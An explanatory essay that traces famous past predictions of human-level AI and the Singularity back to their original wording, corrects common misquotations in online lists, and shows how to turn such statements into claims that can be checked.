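# Past predictions of human-level AI and the Singularity: how to check them and what their failures show

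## What was predicted, and the argument built on it

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. Scientists have predicted dates for its arrival, or for milestones near it, for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. The British mathematician Alan Turing gave a date in 1950, the American economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave several in the decade after that, and the heads of AI companies give them now. Related predictions concern the technological Singularity, a point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and people often cite those predictions as a reason to distrust anyone who gives a date today. How much distrust they justify depends on what each one said would happen, and they were not all about the same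 thing.

### What counts as human-level

Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. Later writers turned this imitation game into the Turing test, and many predictions use passing it as their milestone.

Others define the goal by the machine's general ability. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines it as a machine capable of "human-comparable cognitive performance" and notes that the less ambiguous modern name is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI has no agreed test either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most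 economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. In the large surveys, AI researchers predict when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, meaning when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The predicted dates for "most work" and "every task" can be many years apart, and so can the answers to questions that sound nearly identical. In the large survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the same pool of researchers gave a median answer of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. The second date is 69 years later, and full automation requires employers to use the machines, not just that the machines exist.

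### Four senses of "Singularity"

The oldest well-known use of "singularity" in this sense comes secondhand from the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading toward an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam reports the conversation in his own words, and gives no date for the singularity and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

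In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) had already sketched a route to such an explosion. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to reach a human baby, and a little more to reach the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. By "explosive" Good meant faster than any science had moved before.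 He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not.

An intelligence explosion is supposed to happen after machines reach roughly human level, so a person can expect human-level AI and still doubt that an explosion will follow. Definitions of an explosion also differ in how much they require. Muehlhauser (2012) requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, not that it improve without limit.

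The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the modern use of the word "Singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described its essence as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He considered it singular because nobody living before it could foresee what would follow it, and he called it a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." He remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Under Vinge's definition, the Singularity could arrive without any machine that thinks on its own. He wrote that computers might become superhumanly intelligent, but so might large networks together with their users, people joined closely enough to computers, or people whose brains biologists had improved.

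The inventor Ray Kurzweil put a calendar year on it. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, describes a future period in which technology changes so fast that human life is irreversibly transformed, ending in a merger of biological thinking with machines. Kurzweil's year for this is 2045, and the arithmetic behind it is mostly about hardware. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it:

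- In the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second, and the world will spend about 10¹² dollars a year on computing. That is 10⁹ lots of a thousand dollars, so each year adds at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
- Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains put together is also about 10²⁶. He does not call this moment the Singularity, because he thinks the change will not yet be profound enough.
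- By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ by itself. A year's output is then 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, and Kurzweil dates the Singularity there.

AI Impacts, a project that collects and studies AI forecasts, found no clear reason why Kurzweil set the threshold at a billion times human capacity rather than at human capacity itself. His calculation also leaves out software, but he argued separately that brain scanning and brain modeling were improving exponentially and would provide the design for it in time. He predicted that human-level AI would come before the Singularity, with a machine passing the Turing test by 2029. In a later book, he kept both that date and his date for the Singularity.

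### Dates, conditions and probabilities

Plenty of famous statements about the future of AI have no date in them and could never miss one. Armstrong and Sotala treat as a prediction anything that constrains our expectation of the future, and they sort predictions about AI into four types:

- Timelines and outcome predictions name a milestone and when it will come. Their example is Turing's, which they shorten to an AI passing the Turing test by 2000.
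- Scenarios state what follows if some condition holds. The economist Robin Hanson argued that a human-level AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans state that a particular project would succeed if someone carried it out, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements concern an obstacle, an approach or the field as a whole. The physicist David Deutsch's claim that AI needs a new understanding of epistemology belongs here, and so do arguments that AI is impossible.

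The categories overlap, as Armstrong and Sotala admit. Good's 1965 passage on the ultraintelligent machine is mostly a scenario in which the machine, if people build it, will be better at design than they are. He gave the date in a separate sentence, and a reader could accept the scenario but reject the date. Armstrong and Sotala counted only 95 of the 257 predictions in the database they used as timelines. Timelines are the predictions that matter for an argument about missed dates, and they are called "dated predictions" here. A dated prediction is a statement that some AI event will, or will not, happen by a date that the speaker gives or that a reader can work out. Its horizon is the number of years between the statement and that date.

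Dated predictions also differ in how firmly the speaker commits. Kurzweil wrote without qualification that a computer "will pass the Turing test by 2029", so he was wrong if 2029 ends without such a computer. In 1965 Good wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which means a probability above one half. No such machine appeared, but an event with a 60 percent chance fails to happen four times in ten, so a single miss cannot show that the estimate was bad. Showing that would take many estimates. Vinge's commitment was between Kurzweil's and Good's. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but did not say how surprised. The surveys' 2047 is a central estimate, with substantial probability on earlier and later dates.

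### The best-known predictions

Much of the early reputation of AI forecasting comes from one after-dinner speech. On November 14, 1957, Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh with a text he had written with his colleague Allen Newell, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Its broadest prediction was that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has, but it dated this only to "a visible future." It gave ten-year deadlines for narrower feats, such as winning the world chess championship and writing music that critics would value. Simon never disowned these predictions. When a computer scientist wrote to ask for the reference four decades later, Simon replied that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation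 needed for your prediction about chess*).

For several other early statements, the most careful source is Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker, which went back to the originals to read them in context. One of the most quoted predictions in the field is Simon's from 1960, that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do". Yet in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, and Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, also places the division of labor between people and machines at the center of Simon's essay. Simon could still have meant human-level AI, since a worker can hold a comparative advantage at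 a task even when the machine is better at everything.

The roboticist Hans Moravec appears in many lists of predicted dates for AI, but his prediction was about hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that hardware powerful enough to match the brain's general intellectual performance would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. Such hardware would not by itself be a mind, although Moravec did argue that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better machines.

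| Speaker, year made | Event | Date named | In dispute | Text from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computer plays the imitation game so well that an average interrogator has at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes | About 2000 | No, but often shortened | Turing |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | No | Muehlhauser |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work a man can do | 1980 | Meaning | Muehlhauser |
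| Good, 1962 | Machines set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | No; Good called it a guess and later changed the date | Good |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, "more probable than not" | No | Vinge |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | Problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Date: no year given | Muehlhauser |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life*, 1970 | Machine with the general intelligence of an average human | 1973 to 1978 | Wording: Minsky denied saying it | Muehlhauser |
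| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2023, or 2005 to 2030 | Date: the essay has both | Vinge |
| Moravec, 1998 | Hardware to match the human brain in cheap machines | 2020s | Meaning: hardware only | Moravec |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | No | AI Impacts |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | No | AI Impacts |

Minsky, who appears twice, was another founder of the field. Some of the dates in the table have not passed as of the end of 2026. Both of Kurzweil's are still ahead, Moravec's decade has three years left, and the period after which Vinge said he would be surprised has four.

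### The argument from failure

People have argued for decades that failed predictions about AI are a reason to doubt current ones. In 1993, Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. He named 2005 and 2030 so that he couldn't be accused of continually pushing the date back. Muehlhauser discussed the argument in 2016, describing it as the view that repeated over-hype in the past should lead us to expect over-optimism now. The anonymous website Boys Who Cried AI applies the argument case by case, and its page *Vernor Vinge* classes his prediction as a failure because he wrote "within thirty years." AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* describes the belief that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic as common, but disputes it.

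Current forecasts range from the next few years to the middle of the century. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from computing power and investment, fell in the 2030s. The survey median of 2047 was the most distant, though it was 13 years earlier than the median from the survey one year before.

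Set out in steps, the popular argument against such forecasts runs as follows.

1. Experts have named dates for human-level AI or the Singularity for decades. To check this, someone has to find each prediction in its original words and ask whether the people we remember were typical of the experts of their time.
2. The dates passed and the predicted events did not happen. To check this, someone has to settle what would have counted as success and by what year, and then compare that with what happened, setting aside every date still to come.
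3. Today's forecasts are of the same kind. To check this, someone has to compare the old forecasts with the new ones in their methods, their evidence, their definitions and whether they give a flat date or a probability.
4. So today's forecasts are probably wrong. To check this last step, someone has to know how often forecasts of that kind failed, whether they erred by being too early or too late, and why the same rate of failure should hold now.

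## Tracing a quotation to its first appearance

Most readers come across an old AI prediction as a single sentence with a name and a year, in a list copied from another list. Each time someone copies it, they may drop a qualifying clause or get the date wrong. Tracing a quotation means following the copies back to where the words first appeared and reading the surrounding text.

### The steps

1. Start from the most exact wording, because nobody can search for a paraphrase. Playboy's *The Mind of A New Machine* (1984) has an unnamed researcher predicting in 1957 that computers would be writing "critically acclaimed music" within ten years. The year is right, but the phrase leads nowhere. Simon and Newell's own phrase, "considerable aesthetic value," leads to their paper.
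2. Search for the earliest appearance of those words, and then for earlier statements by the same person. Good's best-known date comes from 1965, but Muehlhauser found a report of 1959 in which Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2." That is a range from about 1972 to 1989. By 1970 Good had moved to 1994, give or take ten years.
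3. Open the page itself, or a scan of it. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from Simon and Newell's talk, including a forecast that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, "or of qualitative statements." Psychologists were already writing their theories as qualitative statements in 1957, so in this form the forecast could hardly fail. The original goes on, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein show in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, with the words "about the characteristics of computer programs."
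4. Read the surrounding paragraphs. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, went back to Good's paper after only ever seeing people cite one paragraph of it. Its first sentence makes human survival depend on building such a machine early.
5. Separate the date of speaking or writing from the dates of printing and reprinting. A deadline of ten years runs from the day the speaker commits to it, and a reprint does not restart the clock. Stanford's libraries hold a copy of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) dated December 30 of that year, while bibliographies list the paper under 1959.
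6. Look for a denial, a correction or a restatement. Letters columns, later editions and interviews are the usual places.
7. Record the edition and the page. Anyone who has seen the words only in another writer's quotation should name that writer too.

### Where the originals are, and why searches miss them

For magazines and books up to about 1980, the main collections are Google Books, HathiTrust and the Internet Archive. Their search engines use text that software has read from photographs of the pages, sometimes wrongly. One scan of the 1970 *Life* article behind Minsky's most famous prediction has "ccmputers" for "computers." It also splits "general" into "gen-" and "eral" at a line break, so a search for "general intelligence" can miss the phrase. Searching for a few unusual consecutive words from the middle of a line, such as "grease a car," works better. Many books still in copyright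 show only a line or two around each match, which is too little to judge the context.

Early AI researchers also put much of their work into technical reports. The US Defense Technical Information Center holds many that the military paid for, and university libraries hold the papers of individual scientists, often with an exact date and a folder number. These collections contain only what someone deposited, and the scanned text contains errors. In the center's copy of Carnegie Institute of Technology's *Computer Science Research Review* (1966), "Table of Contents" appears as "T.bie of Contents." Files that were electronic from the start can also be hard to search. A letter from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1979) survives with formatting codes between the words, so a phrase search will miss it.

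Mailing lists and Usenet, the discussion network that preceded the web, cover the 1980s and 1990s. They are more useful for finding out when a quotation began to circulate than for checking its wording. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list message from 1997, takes the chess forecast from the online lecture notes of the AI researcher Alan Bundy, who cites the 1958 paper. Most messages give no source for the quotation.

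For anything published online since 1996, the standard tool is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of web pages. It finds pages mainly by address, so a searcher has to know the page's original address, and it lacks most pages behind a login and any page its crawler never visited. The date of a copy proves only that the page existed by then. Addresses also change. For example, Muehlhauser's 2016 study, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, now appears under the name Coefficient Giving, which the Open Philanthropy Project's successor adopted in 2025.

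### Simon's twenty years

People usually date Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years to 1965, because they cite it from his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, published that year. The book reprints the prediction from his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", so his deadline was 1980, not 1985.

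The sentence comes from a paragraph about jobs, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Simon starts from the economic doctrine of comparative advantage, by which employers will automate the tasks where machines have the greatest relative advantage in productivity and people will go on doing the tasks where that advantage is smallest. He says he has done some "armchair analysis" of what this means for occupations twenty years ahead, but has time to give only the conclusions. In a sentence that opens with "Technologically," he says that machines will be able to do any work. The next sentence opens with "Economically" and says that people will keep their greatest advantage in work that involves rough physical surroundings or face-to-face service, and in some problem solving that follows no set program. Simon ends by saying he expects people to do somewhat less of an organization's daily work and somewhat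 more of the upkeep of the system that does it.

Lists of failed predictions omit the word "Technologically," which removes the contrast and makes the quotation sound like a forecast that human workers would be obsolete. Simon did not expect that. Even in context, though, the claim about technical ability was wrong, because no set of machines could do all the work a man could do in either 1980 or 1985.

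### Minsky in *Life*

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reports that Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. It would read Shakespeare, tell jokes and play office politics, then educate itself to genius level within months. Darrach says he checked this with other researchers, many of whom thought it somewhat wishful and suggested fifteen years. Even careful writers can get the wording of the prediction wrong. Darrach wrote that the machine "will begin to educate itself," but Muehlhauser transcribed this as "will be able to."

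The article gets easily checked facts wrong. It misspells Shakey's name throughout and calls Alan Turing "Ronald." Darrach wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment and instructions, could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier wrote that the robot could barely negotiate straight corridors.

People who were involved went further, in testimony that Muehlhauser collects from later histories. Bert Raphael, one of the three scientists whom Darrach names as heads of the project, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that the laboratory was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Yet Darrach opens with a scene in which he follows Shakey down a corridor and watches it push a block off a platform. Raphael also said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. McCorduck reports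 that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and Crevier reports that Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up."

A speaker's denial does not settle whether a quotation is accurate, since someone who had said something rash to a reporter would also have a motive to deny it. The timing of Minsky's denial counts strongly in its favor, because he objected when the article came out, years before anyone could know that the prediction would fail. His later account of what he had believed in 1970 is weaker evidence. He said he had shared computer scientist John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser could find for Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981. The wording of McCarthy's own remark is also uncertain. In a 1977 article,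 he asks for 1.7 Einsteins, 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, and five to 500 years, while Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, remembered two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Raphael could vouch for what happened at Stanford, but Minsky worked at MIT, and nothing in Raphael's testimony suggests that he heard the conversation. Minsky's writing from the period is optimistic but less precise. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime," and in 1967 his estimate was a generation. Three to eight years is much shorter than either, though he might have talked more boldly than he wrote.

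The evidence suggests that Darrach probably invented or distorted the line, though only a recording or his notes could settle the question. A careful record would attribute the words to Darrach's report and mention the denial, and the prediction should not count in Minsky's track record. The same caution applies to another famous remark from the article, that computers might "decide to keep us as pets." The article is still good evidence of how the American press presented AI in 1970.

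### The chess forecast

The chess forecast is much better documented. Its ten years ended in November 1967 if counted from the banquet speech, or early in 1968 if counted from the printed version in the first 1958 issue of *Operations Research*. Some writers credit Simon alone, but the journal's entry for Simon and Newell explains, with a line from Genesis about Jacob's voice and Esau's hands, that Simon spoke for both.

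The forecast was that a computer would be the world's chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition." *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, ends the quotation with a full stop before the condition. Others began to reword the forecast almost at once. The mathematician Richard Bellman restated it as the dethroning of the current champion in a letter that the journal received on March 20, 1958, and that Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) reproduces in part. His version is narrower, because the original would also have come true if a computer had taken the title from a later champion.

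Even people who knew the speaker can misremember when and where a prediction was made. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes an obituary by the computer-chess researcher Hans Berliner, who had known Simon since 1967. Berliner placed the forecast in Simon's 1956 inaugural address as president of the Operations Research Society of America. According to the printed record, Simon made it in a banquet speech in 1957.

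Simon and Newell defended their predictions early on, when Bellman criticized them. Bellman thought it irresponsible to write of machines that think, learn and create without explaining the terms. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, they answered in turn his charges that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that they insisted the terms meant exactly what they mean when applied to people. Simon later told Berliner that such predictions mattered because they galvanized a field toward important goals, which suggests that he meant the forecast partly as a challenge. In 1998, Simon advised Rapaport to read the entire article to understand the four predictions, and gave him the pages of a reprint. The attribution is about as secure as it can be for an old prediction, because we have a date, a place, a printed text and a speaker who stood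 by it for forty years.

### Five entries in a 2026 archive

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a catalogue on the website Boys Who Cried AI, lists forecasts that missed their deadlines and some that are still open. It had 37 records at the last count on its front page, each with a quotation, a source and a deadline. The table compares five of its best-known entries with the originals.

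| Entry | As the Archive has it | As the original has it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess | Made 1958, due 1968 | Spoken November 1957, due November 1967 | Wording sound, dates a year late |
| Simon, any work | Made 1965, due 1985 | Published 1960, due 1980 | Dates five years late, context missing |
| Minsky, average human intelligence | Interview in *Life*, due 1978 | Darrach's report, which Minsky denied | Attribution in dispute, denial missing |
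| Moravec, humanlike computers | Made 1988, due 2010 | Hardware in a supercomputer before 2010, in a personal computer by 2030 | Wording not found |
| Kurzweil, Turing test | Made 1999, due 2019 | Disputed passes by 2019, routine passes by 2029 | Material from two different years |

The five-year error in dating Simon's prediction also changes the historical context of its deadline. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions says that twenty years after he wrote, the field was in the middle of the second "AI winter," a period of low funding and low expectations. But Simon wrote in 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980, and the historian Nils Nilsson counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years for AI.

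Moravec's entry in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is the most doubtful. It quotes him, from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, as confident that exponential growth would lead to "computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010." An exact-phrase search finds the sentence only in the Archive. The sentence could still be in the book, because search engines do not cover every page of every book in copyright. But other sources report different predictions from *Mind Children*. Kirkus Reviews (1988) quotes its opening, in which Moravec expects robots with human intelligence to be common "within fifty years," or by 2038. Later in the book, he calculates that if computing power kept growing at its past rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would have enough of it to match a person before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would have enough by 2030.

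The 2010 date probably came from the prediction about the supercomputer, and it was circulating well before the Archive. MIRI (2021), an AI safety research institute, published a mock speech in which Moravec announces strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts." Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) credits the same book with predicting human-level AI for 2028, forty years after publication, and praises its accuracy. Writers therefore disagree about whether the book's prediction failed. In 2004, Moravec himself gave the book's date as "about 2020 or 2030," not 2010, for enough computing power in a machine costing $10,000, though he seems to have misremembered the price.

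A different prediction for 2010 adds to the confusion. In the 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted person-sized mobile robots with lizard-like mental abilities by 2010, and he put human-level machines at 2040. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* dates the lizard sentence to 1988 instead of 1999.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions quotes Kurzweil in two sentences joined by an ellipsis. The first, in which a $1,000 computer matches the computational ability of the human brain, is in the timeline for 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, next to a forecast about invisible computers that Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) locates on page 278. In the second, computers "routinely pass the Turing Test." Kurzweil predicted routine passes in his chapter on 2029, ten years later. For 2019 he predicted only widespread reports of computers passing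 the test, in versions that knowledgeable observers would not accept. The Archive therefore lists as incorrect a prediction that still has three years to run. The entry could instead have used Kurzweil's real misses about 2019, such as displays in contact lenses as an everyday way to communicate.

After correction, the two entries for Simon are still misses, though with different dates, and the other three are unsupported as they stand. Five famous entries cannot give an error rate for the whole Archive, but they show the risk of counting its entries without checking them. Other lists have begun to rely on it. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a timeline covering 23 people that describes itself as "evidence-screened," cites the Archive for a forecast about radiologists. If other lists copy the Moravec sentence from the Archive too, a search will soon find it in several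 places, all with the same origin.

### How often citations go wrong

Nobody has measured how often old AI predictions are misquoted, but medical researchers have measured quotation errors in their own field. They count a quotation as an error if the cited work does not support the statement, whether or not the writer copied any words. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and found errors in about 25 percent of quotations, with serious errors in about 12 percent. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) covered 46 studies and some 32,000 quotations, and found lower rates of 16.9 percent for all errors and 8 percent for serious ones. It found no significant improvement over time, so the drop probably comes from the larger set of studies and not from more careful authors.

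These authors were writing for journals with referees, and most could have opened the work they cited. Compilers of prediction lists usually have neither advantage. They also copy from each other, so errors accumulate. If each of five successive writers had an independent 8 percent chance of introducing a serious error, and nobody corrected one, the chance that the last version had no serious error would be 0.92⁵, or about 66 percent. The real error rate for predictions could be higher or lower, but a one-in-three chance of a serious error after five copies would not be surprising given the entries above.

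Language models have added a new kind of error, the citation to a work that does not exist. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked 636 citations. GPT-3.5 had invented 55 percent of its citations and GPT-4 18 percent. Linardon and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test of the later GPT-4o on mental-health topics. It made up 35 of 176 citations, or 20 percent. The rate was 6 percent for depression, which is heavily studied, and nearly 30 percent for two less-studied disorders. Almost half of the citations to real works contained errors.

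These are not current rates, because newer models have replaced all three and a model that searches the web can open a source before citing it. But human reviewers still miss invented citations. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 in more than 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

An invented prediction is hardest to catch when it is attributed to a real book by someone who held roughly that view. Moravec's line about 2010 could be such an invention, or it could equally be a human paraphrase that somebody later put in quotation marks. No available evidence shows which it is.

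### A short checklist

- Find the page or a scan of it. If only a later quotation is available, cite it as one.
- Count the deadline from the day of speaking or writing.
- Read the paragraphs before and after, and restore any missing words that limit the claim.
- Look for a denial, and note whether it came before or after the deadline.
- Treat several lists with identical wording as one source until one of them proves to have its own.
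- When a search fails, write "not found." A failed search does not prove that anyone invented the quotation.
- Record the edition, the page and the date of the copy consulted.

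## Turning a statement into a claim that can be marked

A reader who has the exact words of a prediction may still be unable to tell whether it came true. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but he named no year and gave no way to tell a substantial solution from a partial one. Marking such a statement requires an event, a date or range of dates, a probability, any conditions that apply, and someone to judge the outcome. Forecasters call these resolution criteria when they write them down in advance. Hardly any famous AI predictions included all of them, so whoever marks the predictions has to supply the rest.

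### Filling in what the speaker left out

Predictions are hard to mark mostly because the predicted event is unclear. An exact year doesn't help if nobody knows what should happen in it. AI Impacts questioned whether Kurzweil's Singularity of 2045 refers to any particular event. Armstrong and Sotala had similar trouble with the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Omega point" in 2040, because a reader has to study his paper to learn what would count as one.

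Dates in predictions are less precise than they look. "By 2029" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, and "within thirty years" needs a starting date. Predictions also usually lack a probability. People say "will" about things they think are only likely, so recording it as 100 percent may make the claim stronger than the speaker intended. It is safer to keep the speaker's words and convert them to a range of probabilities only when a calculation needs one.

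Some predictions are conditional. Simon and Newell's chess forecast assumed that the rules would let computers compete, so it would have been neither right nor wrong if the chess authorities had barred them. Other phrases look like conditions but only describe how the speaker expected the event to happen, and the reader has to decide which are real conditions. Finally, almost no old predictions came with a named judge, so the person compiling the list judges them, usually after learning how things turned out.

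Armstrong and Sotala give a good rule: extract a claim that can be checked without weakening or strengthening "a reviled or favored argument." They don't always follow it. The philosopher John Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognize the truth of a certain sentence about itself. They replace his conclusion with the milder claim that programmers will have to deal with self-reference, and recommend it partly because it is more likely to be true. It probably is more likely to be true, but Lucas would get credit for something he never set out to show.

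One way to keep to the rule is to list every reading that a fair-minded person could have accepted on the day of the prediction, and mark them all. Minsky's "generation" could mean 20, 25 or 30 years, which puts his deadline at 1987, 1992 or 1997. Nobody had substantially solved the problem of creating AI by 1997, so his prediction failed on every reading. If the verdict depends on the reading, the record should show each verdict. The marker should choose the readings before checking the outcome, and be just as strict with predictions that seem to have succeeded.

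### Good's four dates

I. J. Good gave dates for very capable machines at least four times in twelve years. The earliest was in a lecture at IBM on December 17, 1958, published in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. The last was in his 1970 paper *Some future social repercussions of computers*. Muehlhauser provides the wording of that prediction, since the paper's abstract gives only "within a few decades."

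| Year | Event | Date | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958, printed 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2": April 1972 to December 1988 | A guess, assuming success within 100 years |
| 1962 | Machines set off an explosion in science, and what follows | 1978 | A guess, "for what it is worth" |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine that is also the last invention people need make | End of 2000 | "More probable than not" |
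| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | A central estimate with a range |

In 1958, Good gave his estimate of 20 years on the assumption that someone would build the brain within the next 100 years, which he thought was "odds on," or more likely than not. If *p* is the probability he gave to that assumption, *p* is between 0.5 and 1. If 20 years was his middle estimate under that assumption, he gave success by December 1978 a probability of *p*/2, which is between 25 and 50 percent. Recording "artificial brain by 1978" as Good's prediction therefore marks him on an outcome he thought had at most an even chance.

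To get a probability for the far end of the range, a reader has to guess how often Good expected the truth to fall inside the range. If he meant two times in three, with the rest split evenly between the two sides, then five-sixths of *p* falls before December 1988. The probability of success by that date could then be anything from 42 to 83 percent, and his sentence gives no way to narrow it further.

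Good gave the year 1978 again in 1962. It may be the same estimate, since it is 20 years after the lecture, but the prediction now covered more. He wrote that 1978 was his guess for when "all this" would come to pass, and the phrase follows several pages that include the explosion in science, cheap robots and a single machine under the control of the United Nations. A strict reader could require all of these, and a lenient one only the explosion. Good also allowed that people might have to be satisfied with machines that are merely "fantastically useful" for retrieving information.

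The best-known statement comes from Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He thought it more probable than not that, within the twentieth century, people would build such a machine and that it would be the last invention they would need to make. His probability therefore covers both claims together. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964, so he was looking about 37 years ahead, not the 35 implied by the publication date.

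SuperintelligenceRecord, a page on the website Boys Who Cried AI, ends the quotation before the part about the last invention, lists "2000" as the predicted arrival and marks the prediction incorrect. "Did not happen; stated probability above one half" would be more accurate, because a single miss cannot refute a claim that something is more likely than not.

The same paper has a rarely repeated prediction that is much easier to mark because the event is clear, the date is close and the confidence is high. Good wrote that by about 1980 large computers would "surely" have reached a billion pulses per second. The Cray-1, the most famous supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. Because Good was nearly certain, this miss is better evidence of overconfidence than his prediction of an ultraintelligent machine.

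Good has four failures if each statement is counted separately, but only one if failures are counted by person. A compiler who wants a single entry has to choose between a guess for 1978, which makes him look reckless, and a modest probability for 2000, which doesn't. The record should include all four statements, linked as one man's changing opinion. They are not independent tests, because they all rest on the same argument.

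### Turing's five minutes

Turing's 1950 forecast is unusually complete. He believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers, "with a storage capacity of about 10⁹," to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Armstrong and Sotala restate this as a 30 percent pass rate by 2000. Turing did not say how many interrogators there should be, who should pick them, or how sure he was.

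Turing's storage figure could be a condition of the claim or only an estimate of what the job would need. He was counting binary digits, so the figure is about 125 megabytes. Ordinary desktop computers had about that much memory in 2000, so he was right about the hardware but wrong about the programs. The machines that now play the game well are far larger. Llama-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, consists of 405 billion numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times Turing's figure. If the figure is a condition, success by such a model doesn't count. It reads more naturally as an estimate, but anyone who treats it as one should admit that this makes the claim easier to meet.

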